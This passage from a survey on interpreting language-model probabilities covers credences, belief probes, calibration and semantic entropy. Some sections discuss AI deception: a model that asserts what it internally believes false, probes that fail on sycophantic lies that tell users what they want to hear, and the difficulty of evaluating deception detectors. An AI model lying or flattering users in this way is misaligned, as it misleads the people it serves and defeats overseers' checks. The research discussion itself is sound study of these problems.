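On the evidential reading, 0.7 would be the degree to which some body of evidence supports the hypothesis that the coin landed heads. This requires a definite body of evidence and a rule for how strongly it supports each hypothesis. In the coin prompt, the evidence could be the statement that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The rule could be David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Dawid discusses. Under this principle, someone who learns only that an event has a chance of 0.6 should assign it a probability of 0.6. The base models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment didn't follow this rule. Raising the stated chance of heads from 20% to 80% should raise the support for heads by 60 percentage points, but it hardly changed the probabilities they gave heads.

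The models did better when the prompt contained a series of past flips instead. A standard rule for this case treats every possible bias as equally likely beforehand, which gives heads a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

after k heads in n flips. Six heads in ten flips would give 7/12, or 58%. For Llama-3.1-8B, as few as three flips in the prompt brought the probabilities much closer to the coin's actual bias, although even a hundred didn't close the gap.

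In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that the rule fitted better if older flips counted for less. If each new flip reduces the weight of everything before it by 10%, the probability of heads is 38% after five heads followed by five tails, and 62% after the reverse order. Under the standard rule, it is 50% either way. Discounting makes sense if the coin's bias can change, as it did in that experiment, where it switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. It would be a mistake for a coin with a fixed bias. We therefore have to decide which rule is appropriate before we can check whether a model's probabilities match the evidence.

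Most questions come with neither a rule nor a definite body of evidence. The evidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might be the prompt, the whole training text, or whatever the network has retained of that text. Even if the evidence were the whole training text, frequency in it would be a poor measure of support. A rumour that a thousand websites copied from one another is far more frequent than the same rumour on one site, but it has hardly more support.

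Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, sets out the requirements for turning token probabilities into evidential ones. His running example is a system that assesses patients. Given one prompt, the model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Given a reworded prompt with the same information, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing, so their probabilities can be added, giving 0.60 for each prompt. But this is still only the probability that the model uses urgent language. To get a probability for the patient's condition, Dixon requires a list of possible states, a fixed set of evidence, and a reference posterior, which is the probability of each state given that evidence according to a separate statistical model. He then fits a function from the grouped phrase probabilities to the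 reference posterior and tests it on new cases. In the example, the function converts the 0.60 for urgent language into a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent.

Dixon tested the method with two language models, on text compiled from Federal Reserve data and on simulations in which the exact posterior is known. The method recovered the posterior on new cases, and its results were largely stable under paraphrase, though they still depended on the order of the evidence. Because the rule of support comes entirely from the reference model, the converted number can count as evidential support. The raw token probability is a measurement used to estimate that support.

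### Words, responses and events

In their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Wagner and Abend trace much of the confusion to three distributions that can be defined over the same words. The three differ as follows for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | How texts about the toss continue | Possibly well above 60% |
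| Responses | The best answer when asked to predict the toss | 100% |
| Events | How the toss turns out | 60% |

The distribution of words differs from that of events because people don't write down everything they see. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't remove this reporting bias. The two distributions match only if the text consists of faithful reports of what happened.

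The distribution of responses differs from that of the coin flips because the most accurate strategy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Matching the coin's frequencies, by answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" the rest, is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend argue that sampled answers would match the events only if the model had a correct estimate and also answered in proportion to it, and that answering this way is irrational if the goal is accuracy.

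The same difference arises outside coin flips. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often people continue that way. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent continuation, its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticize earlier work for expecting these two probabilities to match and treating the gap as a flaw in the model. The difference also arises with facts. Suppose an economist's most likely date of birth has a 30% chance of being right, and every other date has less. The most accurate policy is to give that date every time, so its probability as a response would be 100%, even though its chance of being right is still 30%.

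Wagner and Abend propose asking the model for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. Its simplest form is stated confidence. When the model is asked how likely the coin is to land heads, "60%" is the accurate answer, so accuracy no longer conflicts with expressing uncertainty. They extend the argument to disagreement among people. If a tenth of the population believes that the Earth is flat, a model that samples from the population's opinions will tell one user in ten that it is. The model can avoid this by giving every user a single answer that describes both the spread of opinion and the evidence.

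Experiments confirm that models can describe distributions that their sampled answers don't follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared eight prompts that asked for one random sample at a time with two that asked for a description of the whole distribution. It measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The samples were off by 0.43 to 0.52 on average, and the descriptions by 0.03. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemini and Qwen3 models. When asked to choose at random from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", models tended to choose "up", although their written reasoning showed a good understanding of the distribution.

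These results support the distinction between responses and reports, but they are weaker evidence that reports will be accurate in ordinary use. Restating a distribution given in the prompt is easier than estimating the chance that a legal answer is wrong. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities that models write are often poorly calibrated. They reply that better training can fix this, because a report at least has the right target.

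### Whether overconfidence is a category error

Many papers report that the token probabilities of post-trained models exceed the share of correct answers, and describe this as a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call that description a category error, because the two distributions were never supposed to match. They are right that the gap alone doesn't show a mistaken estimate, since a model can always guess "heads" without overestimating the coin's bias.

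Token probabilities may predict whether a model's answers are correct even if they were never meant to measure correctness. Similarly, the time students spend on an exam question isn't a report of their confidence, but quick answers may be right more often than slow ones, and a teacher could check this by marking them. Researchers can likewise test whether token probabilities predict correctness, and the result can differ from model to model.

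Wagner and Abend's own argument suggests that the prediction should fail if training produces a perfect predictor of responses, because every answer would then have a probability of 1 and the numbers would contain no information about errors. Real models are not perfect predictors, so an engineer with enough graded answers can still correct the numbers, at least until the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes. The earlier example of reward training works the same way.

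Wagner and Abend also count the common finding of overconfidence as evidence for their framework. This evidence is fairly weak because overconfidence has other causes. Guo and colleagues found it in image classifiers trained with log loss, which is minimized by outputting the true frequency of each label. A sharper test would check whether overconfidence increases when the same model is asked for a best guess instead of a continuation, and whether it increases during reward training.

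In their ICML abstract, Wagner and Abend call explicit reports "the only theoretically sound method" of getting event probabilities from a language model, but in the paper's introduction they make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. This exception is broad, since Dixon's fitted function is arguably such an estimator. In his experiments, which covered two models and a narrow set of tasks, corrected token probabilities were better than the probabilities that the same models wrote out as numbers, even though only the written numbers have the right target.

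## Conceptual analysis: degrees of belief, or nothing well defined

On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief. Someone who calls a model "85% confident" that Fincher directed *Fight Club* seems to mean that the model has a credence of 0.85 in that claim. Keeling and Street ask whether researchers mean such statements literally, whether models have credences at all, and whether the usual methods would detect them.

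### Mental states and summaries of choices

"Credence" has two meanings. For mentalists, a credence is a real psychological state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. For example, someone takes an umbrella because they are fairly confident of rain and want to stay dry. For behaviourists, a credence is a number that an observer infers from someone's choices. If someone will pay up to 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, their credence in rain is 0.85, whatever is going on in their head. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, exactly one set of credences represents the agent as maximizing expected utility.

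Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean a mental state. These researchers cite written reports and repeated answers as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would need consistent choices. Many of them also want models to be honest. Researchers who worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated speaker must think that the model also has a mental state to report honestly.

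The behaviourist method is hard to apply to models. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely, one can offer them a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. One can also pay people according to their Brier score, so that they expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. A prompt can describe a bet, but the model's reply is then more text to interpret.

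### Credence as a share of assent

In a paper revised in November 2025, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition that requires no payments. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this total as(p), and call the total for answers that dissent ds(p). The credence is then

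cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent removes the effect of answers that neither assent nor dissent, such as a statement that an AI model can't discuss the topic. If a model assents with a probability of 60%, dissents with 20% and evades the question with 20%, its credence is 0.75.

The formula produces a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues doubt that every model has beliefs for it to measure. A dictionary contains information without knowing anything. Even a mental state that represents the world need not be a belief. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be wrong to believe it. On their account, a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. The standard in pretraining is predicting text, so a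 false but simple picture of the world would meet it if the picture helped a base model predict its training text. They therefore call base models arational rather than irrational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate norms of rationality, but those norms don't apply to base models.

They argue that training for truthfulness can change the standard. If raters reward true answers, the internal states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true, and can become beliefs. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. They concede that raters can only reward answers the raters believe to be true.

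If a model aims at truth, its credences should obey the laws of probability, so its credences in p and not-p should add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce argued for this by proving that for any set of credences that breaks these laws, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. For example, suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. Its squared errors add up to 0.34 if p is true and 0.74 if p is false. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72, both lower.

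The claim about base models can be disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the related argument that a system trained only to predict text can't track the truth. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it is useful. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking a description of the training goal for a full description of what the trained system does. Hofweber and colleagues can accept all this, because their claim is about a state's function, not its accuracy. The remaining disagreement is largely about which states to call "beliefs". This matters little for oversight, because a state that reliably tracks the truth would be useful whether or not it counts as a belief.

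A bigger problem is that reward training, which is supposed to turn internal states into beliefs, also distorts the formula's measure of their strength. In the earlier example, it raised the model's probability for an answer to 0.92, though the answer had a 60% chance of being right. If the possible answers are "yes" and "no", the formula gives 0.92 as the model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model has become overconfident, but the formula can't distinguish overconfidence from a learned habit of always giving the likelier answer. As Wagner and Abend stress, that habit is compatible with an accurate estimate.

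Hofweber and colleagues limit the definition to "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers. Suppose a model has strong internal evidence that p is false but has learned to assert p. Its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether p is true is high, so the formula gives it a high credence in p. They define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, so identifying a lie requires access to the model's beliefs that doesn't go through its answers. They leave open whether such access is possible. An overseer worried about deception therefore can't rely on their formula.

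### From tokens to propositions

Language models assign probabilities to pieces of text, whereas credences are degrees of belief in propositions. Keeling and Street examine three rules for connecting the two, which they call bridge principles. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and assigns the following probabilities to the first token of its answer.

| Token | Probability |
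|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| sure | 0.03 |
| No | 0.12 |
| probably | 0.12 |
| all others | 0.08 |

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. It ignores "yes" and "sure", which mean the same thing. The additive principle adds their probabilities and gives 0.68. By the same method, the credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.12. The two credences add up to 0.80, partly because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The normalized principle divides 0.68 by 0.80 and gives 0.85. For one-word answers, this calculation is the same as Hofweber and colleagues' formula.

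Keeling and Street reject the normalized principle because it leaves out "probably". Leaving out "triangle" is reasonable, since it doesn't express any attitude to the claim. But "probably" does, and if "Yes" counts because of its meaning, there is no good reason to ignore "probably". Including it would mean combining the probability of each word with the degree of confidence the word expresses, and the distribution doesn't determine those degrees of confidence. If "Yes" and its synonyms express 100% confidence, "probably" 70% and "No" 0%, the weighted average is 0.83. But people also say "yes" when they are 90% sure, and if "Yes" expresses 90% and "No" 10%, the average falls to 0.77.

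Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers because they want to be able to check whether a model follows the norm of saying "I am certain" only if its credence is high. If hedges helped to define the credence, the check would be partly circular. That is a good reason, but the exclusion can produce absurd results. Suppose a cautious model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.09, "no" with 0.01, and "probably not" with 0.90. Because the formula counts only "yes" and "no", it gives the model a credence of 0.90 in a claim that the model usually calls unlikely.

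Another problem is that the probabilities depend on how the question is worded. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" means the same as the original question, but models can give different probabilities for such variants. Using a single wording is arbitrary. Averaging over wordings would require a list of them and a weight for each, and Keeling and Street know of no principle for choosing either.

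Like sampled agreement, the normalized figure depends on the sampling settings. For the distribution above, it is 0.85 at temperature 1, 0.96 at temperature 0.5 and 0.78 at temperature 2. Some software samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that set contains only "Yes", so every sample would agree. Keeling and Street think the natural solution is to sample as the model's training assumed, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, because any credences the model has are presumably stored in its weights.

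That settles how to sample, but it doesn't explain why the spread of a model's answers should reflect how strongly the model believes something. Keeling and Street find no such explanation in the literature. The same explanation is missing for stated confidence, and any single report of confidence also depends partly on chance.

Keeling and Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but unproven. One argument for credences is that some models can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Another argument is that researchers can use a network's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street reply that this could also work if the network had desires that happened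 to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like signal might only separate true from false, without any degrees in between.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein try to make the question testable by proposing to look for beliefs inside the network, where researchers can read and alter everything. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes some of the network's internal activity as input and predicts whether the sentence the network is processing is true. What a probe detects must meet four standards to count as a belief, and it can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

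| Standard | Evidence for a belief | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | It does no better than chance on them |
| Coherence | A claim and its negation get opposite readings, and paraphrases get the same one | Readings change with the wording |
| Uniformity | One probe works for cities, numbers and job candidates | Each subject needs a different probe |
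| Use | Altering the internal state changes the output as a change of belief would | The output stays the same, or changes in unrelated ways |

As an example of use, suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the statement as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the change is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

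No single standard is enough. Accuracy tests need settled facts, and true statements about settled facts also tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify online, so a probe may have learned to detect one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could also give fairly consistent readings.

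Recent evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each of a network's successive layers. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly. But when those statements were negated, the probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked the false ones above the true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0), while probes in the middle layers handled the negations well. The early signal therefore fails the coherence standard, and the later one is a better candidate for a belief.

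*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these together did well. The paper concludes that networks contain both general and specialized signals of truth, and that post-training moves the signal for sycophantic lying further from the others. Overseers would want a probe for cases where a model's answers are misleading, but it seems that they would need examples of the relevant kind of lie to train it.

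Meeting all four standards would be good evidence for beliefs. Good evidence for credences would also require the readings to behave like degrees of belief and approximately obey the laws of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports this for internal readings from 12 models.

### Whether there is a fact to find

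Perhaps the methods disagree because there is nothing for them to measure. In the *Fight Club* example, one distribution gave credences of 0.55, 0.68 and 0.85, and another wording or temperature would have given others. When instruments disagree, the quantity they measure normally still exists. If two thermometers disagree because one hangs in the sun, physics explains which reading is wrong and by how much. No accepted theory does the same for language models, and they also lack the choices with real stakes that help to establish a person's beliefs.

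It is also unclear whose belief a method would measure, because a model can play any character that a prompt describes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that when a fictional scenario encourages deception, a model may be deceiving someone or only playing a part. They also show that a prompt can appear to change a model's beliefs, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere in its context. They think claims about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that the facts may not settle them. A model may be like a library that contains many books supporting a claim and a few rejecting it. We can count the books, but there is no further fact about how strongly the library believes the claim.

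This position is close to the sceptical end of the range that Millière and Buckner describe. Eliminativists consider talk of model beliefs a category error, and fictionalists a useful pretence. Others accept that models represent the world internally but doubt that these representations are stable enough across prompts to be beliefs. At the opposite end, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if they best explain what it does, and that we don't need to inspect its internals.

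The main reply to the sceptics is that human credences are also hard to measure. Elliott writes in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that philosophers disagree about what the numbers represent even for people. If Ramsey believes a claim to degree 0.69, the number could describe where he ranks the claim among the possibilities, how willing he is to bet on it, or how readily he would give it up. The number is also partly conventional, as it is for length or temperature, so a scale that gave the same belief a value of 69 would work equally well.

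Bets don't reliably reveal people's credences either. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that whether someone accepts a bet depends on their credence once it is offered, which may differ from their credence before. If a stranger offers generous odds that a coin will land heads, the offer is a reason to suspect the coin. People's beliefs are also sometimes incoherent, and their answers vary with the wording of a question. People have credences despite these problems, so the same problems aren't enough to show that a language model has none.

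This reply defeats the argument from instability, but it doesn't establish that models have credences. People have desires and act on their beliefs, which gives us independent reasons to attribute credences to them, and those reasons may not apply to models. Models are easier to study in one respect, though. A model can start each conversation in the same state, so a researcher can ask about one claim in many different ways without any answer influencing the next, whereas a person remembers earlier questions and may try to be consistent.

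Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated each of a model's answers as a noisy measurement of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For each question, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, they used 16 prompts that asked for probability judgments, decisions or bets. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. If a model's answers had nothing in common, these predictions would fail. The predictions were good for highly capable models and much worse for weak ones.

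This is the best available answer to the sceptics, because it replaces a general dispute with a test that some models pass and others don't. It also explains how 0.55 and 0.85 could both be imperfect readings of the same thing. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their statistical model also assumes that a language model's written probabilities equal the hidden number on average. Successful predictions therefore support the ranking of cases more directly than the exact values, although the strongest model's decisions did change close to the probability thresholds stated in the prompts.

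They had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A credence may therefore belong partly to a model in a particular conversation, and the model as a whole may have no single credence.

Even a well-defined credence wouldn't show how stable a belief is. In an example from Dies and colleagues, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway more fragile. They measure stability by estimating how often a belief survives when combined with the other claims that the model doesn't reject. In most of their comparisons, the less stable of two equally strong beliefs changed more when a user challenged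 it.

Deferral doesn't require settling the dispute about credences, because a score can be useful whether or not it measures a belief. Detecting lies is different, because a lie is defined by what the speaker believes. Testing a lie detector requires examples in which a model clearly asserts something it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

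## Measurements of token probabilities and repeated sampling

How well a confidence score predicts correct answers depends heavily on how the model was trained and whether it reasons before answering. Base models that answer directly are well calibrated. Post-trained models, which most people use, are often overconfident, but agreement among their repeated answers to the same question distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones much better than their token probabilities do.

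### Early results on multiple-choice questions

Early studies relied on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on such questions, and that calibration improved with size. They also had models answer a question, then read their own answer and label it (A) true or (B) false. The probability of the "true" label, which they called P(True), gives a single-token score even for answers to open questions.

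OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration was clearly worse after post-training. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

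Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the GPT-4 test to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers. In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter, so confidence was almost the same for every question. They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. An engineer can correct overconfidence, but not confidence that stays at 99.9% for every answer.

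ECE can be low even when a model's probabilities are polarized, just as it was low for the earlier model that gave every answer 70%. On an easy test, a model that gives every answer 99.9% and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of only about 0.02. Mistral's models showed little polarization, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause it. P(True) had the same problem because it is also a token probability. Many models gave their own answers scores near 1 that had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right.

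### Why grouped answers might be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues instead studied open-ended questions, measuring a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then among questions where, for example, the largest group of equivalent answers makes up 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time.

Pretraining doesn't reward this directly, because log loss treats every wording as a separate text. But a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss with a simple change. Suppose that on questions where the largest group has a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every text in that group by 6/7 and the probability of every other text by 4/3. The group's total falls to 60% and the rest rises to 40%. When the group is right, the loss goes up by log(7/6), and when it is wrong, the loss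 goes down by log(4/3). The average change is

0.6 × log(7/6) − 0.4 × log(4/3) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

The change requires identifying the questions where the model gives its answer a 70% probability, but not which of those answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining would already have made such a change if the network could easily learn it.

Making the change is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to adjust probabilities from the first token onwards, including those of openings such as "It's" that don't yet name a city. Before writing anything, it therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model could plausibly have such an estimate for the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

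The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason first. It also makes no prediction for models trained on rewards or preferences, because those methods don't minimize log loss. Only one of the argument's three steps has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its largest group, based on that group's share, would lower its log loss | Proved |
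| Pretraining finds every reweighting that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| A reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own final answers from the question | Partly proved: a small addition to the network could represent the reweighting, but training might not find it |

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

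Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its sampled answers also vary more. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated.

Post-trained models were often overconfident. To look for the cause, the researchers compared the base Mistral-7B model with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). Instruction tuning uses log loss, as the base model's training does, while DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. This fits the theory and the earlier KL-penalty derivation, in which reward training raised an answer's probability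 above its chance of being right, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

Models lost their calibration in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Base models became underconfident, while post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Underconfidence arises when the most common answer is nearly always right but appears in a much smaller share of the samples. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 contain various errors, agreement is only 60%, although the most common answer is correct.

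In this case, 60% understates the system's accuracy if it returns the most common answer among the samples. If it instead returns a single solution picked at random, 60% is exactly the chance that the user receives the right number.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation more directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was worst where this prediction was hardest, mostly in step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

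The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would fit the theory.

### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Sampled agreement looks only at the largest group. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, takes all the groups into account. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

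H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. Here are three possible sets of 100 answers to the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?"

| Answers | Sampled agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name Fincher, in various wordings | 100% | 0 |
| 40 name Fincher, 35 Coppola and 25 Tarantino | 40% | 1.08 |
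| 40 name Fincher and 60 each name a different director | 40% | 3.13 |

If the first set contained ten wordings in equal numbers, an entropy computed over wordings would be log 10, or 2.3, which would wrongly suggest a lot of uncertainty. The other two sets have the same agreement, but the last has a higher entropy because its answers are far more scattered. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense. Users must choose a threshold above which to distrust an answer.

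High semantic entropy detects errors that change from one sample to the next, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Like sampled agreement, it can't detect an error that the model repeats, even with more samples. If all 100 answers name the same wrong director, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they were all correct.

Both scores can also raise false alarms. Müller and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question can have several valid answers. If someone asks who directed *Psycho*, a model might name Alfred Hitchcock or Gus Van Sant, who remade the film in 1998. The grouping step can also split equivalent answers or merge different ones. Such errors are unlikely when the answers are numbers but hard to rule out when they are paragraphs.

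### Reasoning models

Developers now commonly train reasoning models with rewards for answers that software can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tracked its confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's accuracy improved during training, but its confidence rose more, from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

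Rewards alone favour putting all the probability on the best-scoring answer. That would be harmless if the model were always right, but Ma and colleagues argue that it also concentrates its probability on one answer in similar problems that it gets wrong.

The effect of this training seems to vary by developer. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability of their final answer letter approached 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options at length. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration roughly matched or exceeded that of base models. Differences in training are the most plausible cause, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about their methods for anyone to check.

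Good calibration on multiple-choice answer letters doesn't carry over to open questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. It compared the length-corrected probability of the whole response, the length-corrected probability of the final answer alone, and the share of 100 further samples that agreed with the answer.

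| Score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.622 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |

The probability of the final answer did worst on every measure, probably because the reasoning, sound or not, has usually determined the answer by then. Agreement among sampled responses avoids this problem because each response starts its reasoning afresh. It was well calibrated in mathematics, but on factual questions it was still off by 14 percentage points on average, and it required 100 additional responses per question.

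Müller and colleagues also found that agreement worked best on long answers. They analysed 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions and concluded that agreement stays calibrated through many steps of reasoning, while P(True) and the other scores they tested fail. This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning breaks calibration.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. In multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model to judge each option separately and measured agreement among those judgments, not among final answers. They also summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If answers with 50%, 60% and 70% agreement are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the correlation is perfect, even though agreement is 20 points below accuracy in every bin. But they also report that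 the calibration plots look well aligned, so the conflict isn't fully resolved. Both studies are still consistent with the weaker claim that higher agreement usually means higher accuracy. That may be enough for deferral, as long as someone uses graded answers to check how accurate answers are at each level of agreement.

### From token probabilities to event probabilities

Token probabilities can differ even more from the chances of events than from the accuracy of answers. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin. Both gave "heads" an average probability of at least 0.998, even when the prompt said the coin was fair. Asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, and specifying a fair die only lowered it to 0.92. Heads and 4 are acceptable responses because both are possible outcomes, but the token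 probabilities are useless as estimates of their chances, which are 1/2 and 1/6 for a fair coin and die.

The results depend heavily on the format of the request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also tested a base model and its instruction-tuned version by having each list 20 samples in one response. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the base model's lists were within 0.20 of the target distribution on all five tasks, and the instruction-tuned model's were within 0.10. A model writing a list can take its earlier samples into account, which it can't do across separate requests.

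Even as estimates of how people continue a text, model probabilities can be far off. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models with people who had filled in the next word of a sentence. The models gave a probability of around 0.25 to words that 75% of people chose. The models may still estimate frequencies in text accurately, because people who complete a sentence on request may give the most obvious word more often than writers use it.

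Dixon fitted his conversion from phrase probabilities to event probabilities on 240 simulated scenarios for each of two models, and tested it on 100 new ones. Before conversion, the entropy of the phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the exact ones, so the raw numbers didn't show which cases were uncertain. After conversion, the correlation was 0.74. A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), includes a scenario in which the raw probabilities gave a falling market almost all the probability, while a rising one was more likely under the reference calculation.

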